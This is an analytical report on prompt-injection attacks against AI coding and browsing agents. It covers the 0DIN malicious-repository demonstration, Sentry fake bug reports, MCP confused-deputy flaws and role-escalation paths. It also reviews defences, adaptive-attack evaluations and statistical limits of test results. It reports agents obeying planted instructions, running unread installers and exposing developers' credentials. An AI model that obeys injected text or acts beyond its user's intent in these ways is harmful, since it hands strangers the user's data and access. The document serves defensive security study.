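The claim that there is only ever a next token is true of a model's output and the form of its input, but the model may still distinguish instructions from data internally. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of ordinary models. After several layers of processing, the classifiers could reliably tell instructions from data. Pant and colleagues compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 300 system prompts and 300 user messages. The distance between the two groups rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at the eighth layer, then fell to 0.76 at the last. Some of this distance may reflect differences in subject and style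 between system prompts and chat messages. The measurements suggest that models do form some kind of distinction but are not compelled to act on it. Elsewhere in his post, David C makes the narrower claim that current models do not enforce a security boundary, which is easier to defend.

### Building the boundary into the model

Giving a model separate fields for instructions and input does not protect it from injection the way a parameterised query protects a database. When Willison first suggested separate fields, OpenAI already offered a model that had them, and text in the input could still hijack it. By April 2023, he thought enforcing the separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model architecture of the time.

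ASIDE, a design by Zverev and colleagues, separates instructions from data inside the model. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and normally a word has the same embedding in the user's request as on a stranger's web page. ASIDE leaves instruction embeddings unchanged and rotates data embeddings by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The application decides which tokens count as data, and an attacker can't change that by typing a fake start-of-instruction marker, as he could if roles were only labels in the text. The researchers then trained the altered models on ordinary examples of instructions and answers that included no attacks.

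The researchers tested this on six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and compared each with a version that used only markers and a written explanation. To measure how well a model separated instructions from data, they placed an unrelated instruction sometimes among the instructions and sometimes in the data. A model scored high if it followed that instruction only when it appeared among the instructions. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. The average success rate of indirect attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another, though one Llama model did slightly worse on the second. The rotation itself seems to be responsible, because the model obeyed the planted text nearly twice as often when the researchers gave that text the embeddings of an instruction.

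So a model without a built-in boundary may still be given one, but ASIDE guarantees only that the label reaches the model. The model learns from examples how to respond to the label, and a few percent of attacks still succeeded, or a third on the harder test. A database engine follows a rule that never runs the contents of a name field, whereas ASIDE only makes a model more likely to treat labeled text as data, so an attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that works. The experiments also covered only single exchanges. An agent reads its own earlier output, tool results and summaries over hundreds of steps, and someone has to decide which of these are data.

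*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a newer design that lets fewer attacks succeed. It also has the application label each token by its origin, and it suppresses the influence of the least trusted tokens inside the model. For one base model, the attack success rate was about 0.5% or lower on four test sets. The design also withstood two adaptive attacks in which the attackers could inspect the model's internals and optimise the wording over 2,000 steps. The paper explains this by noting that no wording can change a token's label. But an attack can succeed without changing the label if the model acts on text that carries it, and testing is again needed to find out whether some wording achieves this.

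Pant and colleagues offer a proof that testing can never settle whether a model built on today's architectures has a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if it makes the same decisions about refusals, tool calls and writing to memory for any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing, however they are worded or encoded. They argue that because instructions and data use the same words, and so the same embeddings, even the best possible test for telling their representations apart is sometimes wrong. With equal numbers of each kind, its error rate is ½(1 − *TV*), where *TV* measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At *TV* = 0.9, the best test is wrong 5% of the time. Untrusted text also feeds into the computation that produces a tool call, as it must if the model is to use what it reads. Finally, one meaning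 can be encoded in infinitely many ways, and training covers only finitely many of them.

Training alone therefore cannot guarantee the property. The paper also claims that the property must fail for some text, but this does not follow, because a model can behave correctly on an input that nobody checked. The property also differs from resistance to injection, since a model that obeyed a malicious web page equally in plain English and in code would satisfy it. The theorem exempts architectures with a permanent origin tag. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among these, but ASIDE's results show that attacks can succeed even with such a tag. The theorem also exempts systems in which software outside the model decides whether a tool call may run, and such systems can still offer a firm guarantee about a particular harm. The NCSC's conclusion survives in a modest form. Developers can build a boundary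 into a model, but so far it is a learned one, and nobody knows how to verify it for every input. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team similarly describes indirect injection as a problem that one does not "solve" and move on from.

An equivalent of the parameterised query would also have to leave the data intact. A parameterised query lets a database store a surname containing an apostrophe unchanged, and an agent summarising an email should likewise report that the sender asked for a payment. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes between models that execute a planted instruction, models that process it as part of the data and models that ignore it. A defence that makes the model skip the passage will achieve a low attack success rate but lose content the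 user wanted.

Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection in a way that better architecture cannot remove. In a database application, the programmer writes every command in advance, and the program never needs to take instructions from data such as a customer's surname. But users regularly want an agent to follow directions in what it reads. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) still lists a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data as an open question. One popular definition, that a model should follow no instruction in text tagged as data, would forbid an agent from following a recipe.

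### A repository without hostile text

In June 2026 Hall and Engelbrecht, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated a prompt injection attack in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. In their scenario, a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The agent reads the setup notes, meets a routine error and runs the initialisation step that the project's documentation prescribes. That step fetches a command from a location the attacker controls and executes it. The attacker then has an interactive session on the developer's machine, with the developer's rights and access to the credentials stored there. The harmful command was never in the project, so no one reviewing the project could have found it, and the attacker could replace it at any time. Hall and Engelbrecht report one working attack chain and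 no success rate, so their demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

In this attack, which is called indirect prompt injection, the setup notes were in plain view, their wording was what an honest project would use, and the developer wanted the agent to follow them. The usual description of indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data, therefore fits this case badly.

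*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that the usual description of prompt injection confuses a mechanism (a prompt inside data) with a violation (acting on a command from an unauthorised source). Its own definition considers only whether the source was authenticated, so it covers an attacker's notes but also those of every honest project that the user doesn't control. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore adds a second condition, that the action does not serve the user's objective. If a user tells an agent to follow a stranger's recipe, an instruction to set the oven to 350°F is not an injection, but an instruction to email out all the user's data is.

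Under this definition, whether the 0DIN case was an injection depends on what counts as the agent's action. Initialising the project served the developer's objective, so there was no injection if the action was only running the initialisation step. But that step also gave a stranger a session on the machine, which did not serve the objective, so there was an injection if the action includes everything the step set off. Command filters fail because of the same ambiguity.

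It is more useful to ask who was entitled to direct what. By requesting the setup, the developer let the project's author choose the steps, but Chang and colleagues note that authority delegated in this way stays within the limits of the user's task and the system's policy. The author was entitled to name the packages the project needs, but the request did not entitle him to the developer's credentials. In a textbook injection, the writer has no authority over the agent, whereas here he had a little and used it to obtain much more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly attributes the weakness to the structure of authority, and treats it as more severe the more rights the agent has at that moment.

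One can reasonably argue that this is not prompt injection. The text never diverted the agent from its task, and a person who followed the same notes would have lost the same credentials. The harm came from the kind of borrowed program that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. Whatever the name, perfect separation of instructions and data would not have helped. ASIDE would treat the setup notes as data, but the agent would still follow their steps because the user's instruction required it.

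An agent makes the old problem worse if it checks less than a careful person would. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a test in which Claude 4.5 Opus read a project's instructions thoroughly and then ran the installer without opening it. Neither of the two models tested looked inside the file in any run. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) requires, among other things, that each installed package come from a trusted index and be the one the developer intended, and finds that current agent workflows verify neither. The paper also notes that an attacker can put the same kind of instruction in front of an agent by making a small change to a popular project's documentation, without needing a suspicious new project.

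Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. In their example, this would have exposed a script that executes whatever a remote record contains, which many experienced developers would refuse to run. The display offers less protection if the attacker changes the record after the agent shows it and before the command runs. A sandbox that cuts off the network and hides the credentials doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack.

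### How common injected text is

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injected instructions on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages each month. The team first looked for familiar phrases, then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place on its page, and finally checked the results by hand. Most matches in a simple search were articles explaining prompt injection.

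Many of the remaining injections were mild. Some were pranks that change an assistant's tone, and some asked for certain context in summaries of the page. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and several sites carried commands meant to delete a visitor's files, but most of these looked like individual experiments. Google found few of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

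The independent study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million, spread over only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Site operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites, and under 2% were in visitors' comments. In the study's wider collection, which added results from two other search services, about 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, and the most common template was only a request for random numbers. In trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%.

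Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes an open web slowly filling up with traps, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The figures are also a poor guide to the danger for a particular agent. Common Crawl contains no private email and little social media, and an attacker with a specific victim would write to that person or post in a project they use. Both searches also started from known phrases, so neither would have matched setup notes as ordinary as those in the 0DIN project.

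## How well models resist injected instructions

Most injected text on the public web is crude, and models ignore nearly all of it. The danger to an agent depends more on how its model responds to an attacker who knows how such models behave and has time to try different wordings. Developers mainly use three methods to make a model resist. They train it to rank messages by role, they mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and they scan tool results for injection attempts. All three depend on the judgement of a model or detector, unlike designs that limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

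### Ranking messages by role

OpenAI's models recognise system, developer, user and assistant roles, and rank a fifth role, for tool results, below them. Anthropic's and Google's models use a similar ranking with four roles. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that the major providers train their models to follow the higher role when two messages conflict. A fetched web page arrives in the tool role, so the model should follow the user's request for a summary over an instruction in the page to send a file to a stranger.

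Vaughan (2026) summarises a study in which Kariyappa and Suh gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, long contexts with conflicting instructions. Sometimes a model overlooked the system rule that applied. Sometimes it noticed the conflict but gave priority to the wrong message, and sometimes it reasoned correctly but still broke the rule in its response. The most common failure differed between models, so a remedy such as repeating the rule near the end of the context would probably help some models much more than others.

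Ranking instructions also does nothing when they don't conflict, as in the 0DIN demonstration, where the developer wanted the agent to follow the setup notes.

### Untrusted text in a trusted role

A role records where the harness put a piece of text, not who wrote it. Li and colleagues studied the difference with a formal model in which each source of context has three properties:

*S* = (*s*, *ρ*, *σ*)

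Here *s* is the text, *ρ* is the role in which it enters the context, and *σ* is its scope, which determines how widely the harness loads it. Session scope covers one session, project scope covers every session in one project, and user scope covers all of the user's projects.

Suppose an attacker controls source *j*, and text from it later appears in source *k*, either verbatim or in similar form. If *ρ*ⱼ < *ρ*ₖ, the attacker's text has gained priority. If *σ*ⱼ < *σ*ₖ, it has gained reach and can return after the original session ends. Li and colleagues call both changes context privilege escalation.

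Sometimes the model itself copies injected text into a more trusted role. A tool result can lead the agent to save text in a memory file, which holds standing instructions that the harness loads into each new session. The attacker's text then has the same role as the rest of the memory file. In other cases the harness moves the text into a more trusted role without any help from the model. The version of Claude Code in the study put recent commit messages in the system role, and Gemini CLI put file names in the user role. An outside contributor to a project can write both.

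CORA, an analysis tool built for the study, measures how common this is. It searches a harness's code for sources of context, plants a random string in each one, and checks in which role the string reaches the model. Across 12 harnesses, it confirmed 282 sources, of which 183 (65%) reached the model in the system role and only 30 (11%) in the tool role. Configuration files accounted for 97 sources, and memory and instruction files for 68. Another 79 were third-party components such as MCP servers and skills, which are short instruction files for particular tasks. Most of the harnesses put skill descriptions in the system role, so a skill's publisher writes text that ranks above the user's request.

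Many of these sources are the user's own settings, which belong in a high-priority role and which an attacker can reach only through the agent. Files with no fixed author are harder to assign a role. For example, a project's instruction file enters the context as a user message in Codex and Claude Code, but as a system message in six other harnesses, including Cline and OpenCode. Either role is defensible for a team's own project, but if the project comes from a stranger, using a system message gives the stranger's instructions priority over the user's.

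The researchers then tested 1,761 paths from a lower source to a higher one. For each path, CORA planted a harmless instruction in the lower source and ran the agent. It then deleted the instruction and started the agent again with an unrelated request. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the agent loaded the instruction from the higher source in 1,315 cases and obeyed it in 1,034. In Claude Code, which had 51 such paths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the instruction in 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 31.

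These counts show that the paths exist, but they are a poor estimate of how often a theft would succeed. They could be too high because the planted instruction was to do something like run a "hello world" script, which a model might reasonably do even if it would refuse to upload a key. But CORA also used one simple template for its instructions, and a skilled attacker would vary the wording, so the counts could instead be too low.

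OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions with mitigations. Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a list of every source a harness loads, with each source's role and scope. ASIDE and similar designs have the same problem because they also rely on the application to label text correctly.

### Marking and scanning

Marking leaves the untrusted text in the context but changes its appearance. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) introduced three versions: putting delimiters around the text, inserting a marker throughout it, and encoding it. All three were meant to signal to the model where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test of one version on email. Google inserted a special token after every eight characters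 of the sender, subject and body, and added a warning to the system instructions.

Google's experiments suggested that marking instead worked mainly because the inserted tokens changed how the model divided the attack's trigger phrases into tokens, which made the phrases less effective. If so, marking should be less effective against attacks that don't rely on particular phrases, and Google expected it to work poorly in some languages. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines the technique with hardened system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields.

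A scanner, typically a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known injections, examines the text separately and blocks whatever it classifies as suspicious. Claude Code's auto mode has a milder response, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A probe checks web pages, file contents and tool outputs for attempts to take over the model, and if it finds one, the service adds a warning to the context. The model then has to weigh the warning against the injected text.

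### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many developers test a defence against a fixed set of injections that others wrote earlier. An adaptive attack is tuned against the specific defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, compared the two kinds of test on 12 published defences.

Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds wording selected by an optimisation program. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on known attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors. Data Sentinel and MELON use a secret test. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as hostile if the model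 fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags a possible attack if the agent makes the same tool calls. RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten address prompt injection.

The adaptive attacks all worked by repeatedly proposing texts, scoring them against the defended system, and using the best ones to propose more. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidates, the researchers ran each one against the agent, and another model rated from 1 to 10 how close it came to succeeding. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. In other versions, the researchers trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning or used the target model's gradients. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

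The search results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, show how little the fixed attacks had revealed:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
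| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search found a working text in about half to four fifths of the scenarios, usually within 100 queries. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the fixed attack succeeded 5% of the time and the search 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case the researchers tried.

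PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine company procedures, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate business text.

People did better than the search. Together, the participants beat all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search beat 69%. Among participants who tried every scenario, the best beat 75%. But most individual submissions failed. In the challenge with MELON and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, for example, only 1.1% succeeded. A defence can therefore stop nearly all individual attempts and still be beaten by the group as a whole.

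The test conditions favored the attackers. Their search used the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider wouldn't normally see, and the scenarios came from a benchmark. But a real attacker can install the same coding agent on their own machine and test wordings for as long as they like, and the victim sees only the final version. The tests also don't show how well newer models would resist the same methods.

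Some developers use "adaptive" for a weaker test than one that invents attacks for the particular defence. Anthropic uses it for an internal attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each browser environment. This is more demanding than replaying a list of old attacks.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs evaluated newer models for Anthropic in the current versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It wrote 72 injection scenarios, which it did not show to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times against each model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as theft of private data or financial fraud. The Claude models tested were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

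| Agent | Without a reviewing model | With a reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (Full Access) | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

The percentages are consistent with 720 attempts per model in each mode, which would mean 137 and 42 successes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude figure without review is consistent with 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

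Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. Holding back the scenarios reduces the risk that Anthropic could prepare its models for those particular attacks. The two companies' agents used the same browser tools, which Trajectory Labs supplied. These tools lacked the protections of the vendors' own browser extensions, so ordinary users of either product might get different results. Anthropic also says that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement.

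Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Such attacks may work better on other Claude models than on an OpenAI model, which would make the gap between the companies more striking, but Anthropic may also have trained its later models against the kinds of attack that had worked on earlier ones. Nobody tuned the attacks on the models under test or on auto mode, so the evaluation shows how well the models resist new attacks that a capable tester tuned on a different target. This makes it closer to the fixed-attack columns in the results of Nasr and colleagues than to the search columns, and GPT-5 Mini's zeros are a reason for caution.

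The evaluation also provides little evidence of how much auto mode helped the Claude models. If it made no difference, two successes spread at random over the guarded and unguarded runs would still both occur in the unguarded runs about one time in four. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drop from 137 successes to 42 is much better evidence that a reviewing model helps.

### How much zero successes can establish

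A model with a low but real failure rate can survive 720 attempts by luck. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate at which a run of zero successes would still happen one time in twenty. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the bound follows from

(1 − *p*)⁷²⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.42%. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

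But the ten tries at each scenario are unlikely to be independent. A model that recognises a planted instruction the first time will probably recognise it again, so the other nine tries add little information. In the extreme case, all ten always have the same outcome, and the effective sample size is 72, the number of scenarios. The same calculation with 72 in place of 720 gives a bound of 4.1%, ten times as high.

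The correct bound probably lies in between. If *r* is the correlation between tries at the same scenario, the 720 attempts are worth about 720 / (1 + 9*r*) independent ones. At *r* = 0.5 this is 131 attempts, which gives a bound of 2.3%. Because no attempt succeeded, *r* cannot be estimated from the results. Running three Claude models raises the number of attempts to 2,160, but all three faced the same 72 scenarios, so attempts at the same scenario may still be correlated.

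Results from other tests suggest that the correlation is substantial. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Benchmarks by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions, and other tests in Anthropic's system cards report success rates for both single and repeated attempts:

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
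|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the last two rows from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The prediction column is calculated from the single-attempt rates, assuming that attempts are independent. In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than predicted, probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. If so, repeated attempts on 72 scenarios provide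 far less evidence than 720 independent attempts would.

### Why retries favour the attacker

An average success rate treats all attacks as equally likely, but an attacker can choose which one to use. If one scenario in 72 worked every time and the rest never did, the average would be 1.4%, yet anyone who found that scenario would always succeed. Even the 0.09% average for Claude without auto mode could include an attack that works far more often. If both successes came from the same scenario and the same model, that attack works about one time in five.

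An attacker can also reach many agents with the same injected instructions. If 100,000 sessions read a page containing them and 0.09% obey, the attacker gains control of about 90 sessions. A user who runs one agent on private files may accept a 0.09% risk, but a vendor running all 100,000 sessions can expect some of its users to be harmed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test in which Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents with injected instructions. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes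 rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

The participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually don't have this information. But participants could make only one injection, at one point, and couldn't send a second message after the agent replied. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning turned off. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about a tenth as often in the competition as on Gray Swan's benchmark of especially strong attacks, where the rate was 4.7%. Success rates depend on the attacks as well as the model, so two rates are comparable only if the attacks are the same.

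Newer models resist the same attacks considerably better. Schneier gives the attack success rates within 15 attempts as 2.0% for Opus 5 and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. The rates for two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 were 30.4% and 43.9%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though these are Anthropic's figures for its own software. Schneier thinks that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases.

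Attacks designed for auto mode have had more success than those in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an injection that led agents to run an attacker's code when a user asked them to check a library for security problems. It worked in Claude Code's auto mode with several models, including Sonnet 5, which had no failures in the evaluation, and in Codex's Auto-review mode with GPT-5.5. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. Neither result gives an average success rate for attacks on auto mode, but both show that someone who studies the product can find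 an attack that a general set missed.

Vendors remain difficult to compare because they publish different results. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers, with rates for repeated attempts in several of them. OpenAI gave a single score for connectors, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Independent competitions fill some of the gap. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times since late 2025, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new three-week contest with prizes for injections that work against production agent harnesses. Such a contest tests the combination of model, role assignment and scanning that users run, against people who can adapt to it.

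## The agent as a confused deputy

In the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker had no rights on the developer's machine and did not bypass any access checks. Instead, a program with rights there acted on the attacker's behalf. A program that holds authority from one party and is led by another to misuse it is called a confused deputy. Operating-system designers knew of this problem and had a remedy for it long before language models existed, but whether that remedy works for agents is disputed.

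### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper describing events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so the compiler recorded them in its own file in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write any file in that directory.

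SYSX also contained the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Every component did what its programmers had intended, and Hardy shows that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse all output to SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want to put output there. Blocking the billing file by name protects only that file, and someone would have to change the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare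 added the licence, and finding the mistake would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate. It was supposed to use its own licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only a name. When the customer named a file that the customer had no right to write to, the compiler's licence allowed the write anyway.

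Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file were already becoming unmanageable, and required fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

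His preferred remedy was capabilities, tokens that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer passes it another for the output file. A customer who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, and the file's name alone grants no access, so the compiler doesn't have to check anything. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, gives a version for Unix. The program that launches the compiler opens the output file with its own limited rights, then passes the compiler a descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. A process cannot gain access to a new file by guessing a descriptor number.

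Hardy had a stake in this conclusion because he worked for Key Logic, which had built a capability-based operating system, but his argument about the compiler is sound regardless. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

### Two meanings of the term in MCP

Writers on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) use "confused deputy" for two different problems. One is a login flaw described in MCP's security guidance. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many agent applications to one outside service. The user approves access through OAuth, a standard that lets an application obtain a token for someone's account without learning the password. Each application registers with the proxy and receives its own identifier, but the proxy uses a single fixed identifier with the outside service. The service therefore can't tell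 the applications apart.

When a user approves access for a trusted application that connects to a service through a proxy, the service may leave a cookie in her browser to record her consent. The cookie refers to the proxy's identifier, so it covers every application that uses the proxy. If an attacker registers his own application with the proxy and gets the user to open a link that starts a login for it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The attacker then receives a login code, which he can exchange for access to the service as that user.

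The deputy here is the proxy, which uses the consent given for one application to let in another. As in Hardy's case, one party decided where to use a right that another had supplied. But this flaw has a definite fix. The proxy has to keep a list of the applications each user has approved and check it before contacting the outside service. For a new application, it must show a consent page with the application's name, the rights it requests and the address that will receive the token. A developer can write a test for each requirement, because none involves judging what a piece of text means. The guidance also mentions confused deputies in connection with servers that forward tokens issued for someone else, a practice that MCP's token rules forbid.

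In the second sense of the term, the agent is the deputy, and text it reads leads it to misuse the user's rights. This can happen even if every login was correct. SC Media suggests asking whether each tool that can change something verifies that the user requested the action, or only that the agent is allowed to call the tool.

Common toolkits for building agents leave that check out by default, according to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. (The "capability" in its title means access to a tool, not one of Hardy's tokens.) These toolkits control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call, so an agent allowed to make payments can end up able to make any payment. The paper proposes ScopeGate, which checks each call before it runs and blocks unauthorised ones. The model then no longer decides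 whether a call is allowed, but someone still has to specify which calls the user would want. The user's earlier choices settle this for the proxy, but often nobody has specified it for an agent with an open-ended task.

### The Sentry attack

*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, published by the company Tenet Security in June 2026, describes an attack of this second kind that uses the error-tracking service Sentry. A website that uses Sentry collects crash reports from its visitors' browsers, so the key for submitting reports has to be in the site's public code. The key grants only write access, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish.

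Tenet submitted false reports with a section that imitated Sentry's own advice on how to resolve an error. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched a false report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command that the report recommended. The rights involved at each step were as follows:

| Step | Who acts | Right used | Reason the right exists |
|---|---|---|---|
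| Submit the false report | A stranger | Public write-only key | Visitors' browsers need to report crashes |
| Ask for a fix | The developer | Control of the agent | The developer started it |
| Fetch the report | The agent, through Sentry's MCP server | Read access to the project's errors | The developer connected the server |
| Run the recommended command | The agent, through the harness | Everything the developer's account can do | The agent inherits the developer's rights |
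| Collect credentials | The stranger's program | The same rights | The operating system gives a program its user's rights |

The stranger, who had only the right to submit a report, gains the developer's rights. According to The Hacker News (2026), a successful attack can expose environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), version-control credentials and the addresses of private projects.

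Tenet argues that security products miss the attack because "every action in the chain is authorized" (quoted in Hackread's *Agentjacking*). The actions are authorised only in the sense that they pass the access checks. The company authorised strangers to report errors, and the developer authorised the agent to fix them, but nobody authorised a stranger to choose a command for the developer's machine. The operating system checks only whose account the command runs under, so the assumption that a request made under a user's credentials shows what the user wants fails here.

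In Hardy's case, the Tymshare customer who caused the damage ran the compiler himself and supplied only a file name, and the compiler's fixed code applied the wrong authority to it. In the Sentry attack, by contrast, the victim starts the agent, and the attacker suggests a whole action, which the model could have rejected.

Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible", and only added a filter for one string. Sentry's position is reasonable on accepting reports, since it can't easily distinguish real crash reports from fake ones. Its position is weaker on the MCP server, which could keep public text visibly separate from Sentry's own advice. That separation might not help much, though, because the agents in Tenet's tests ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

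TechSpective (2026) reports that Cloudflare and Datadog also have public keys for submitting errors. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) describes how instructions hidden in Microsoft's development platform can lead agents, again acting with the developer's permissions, to sensitive data.

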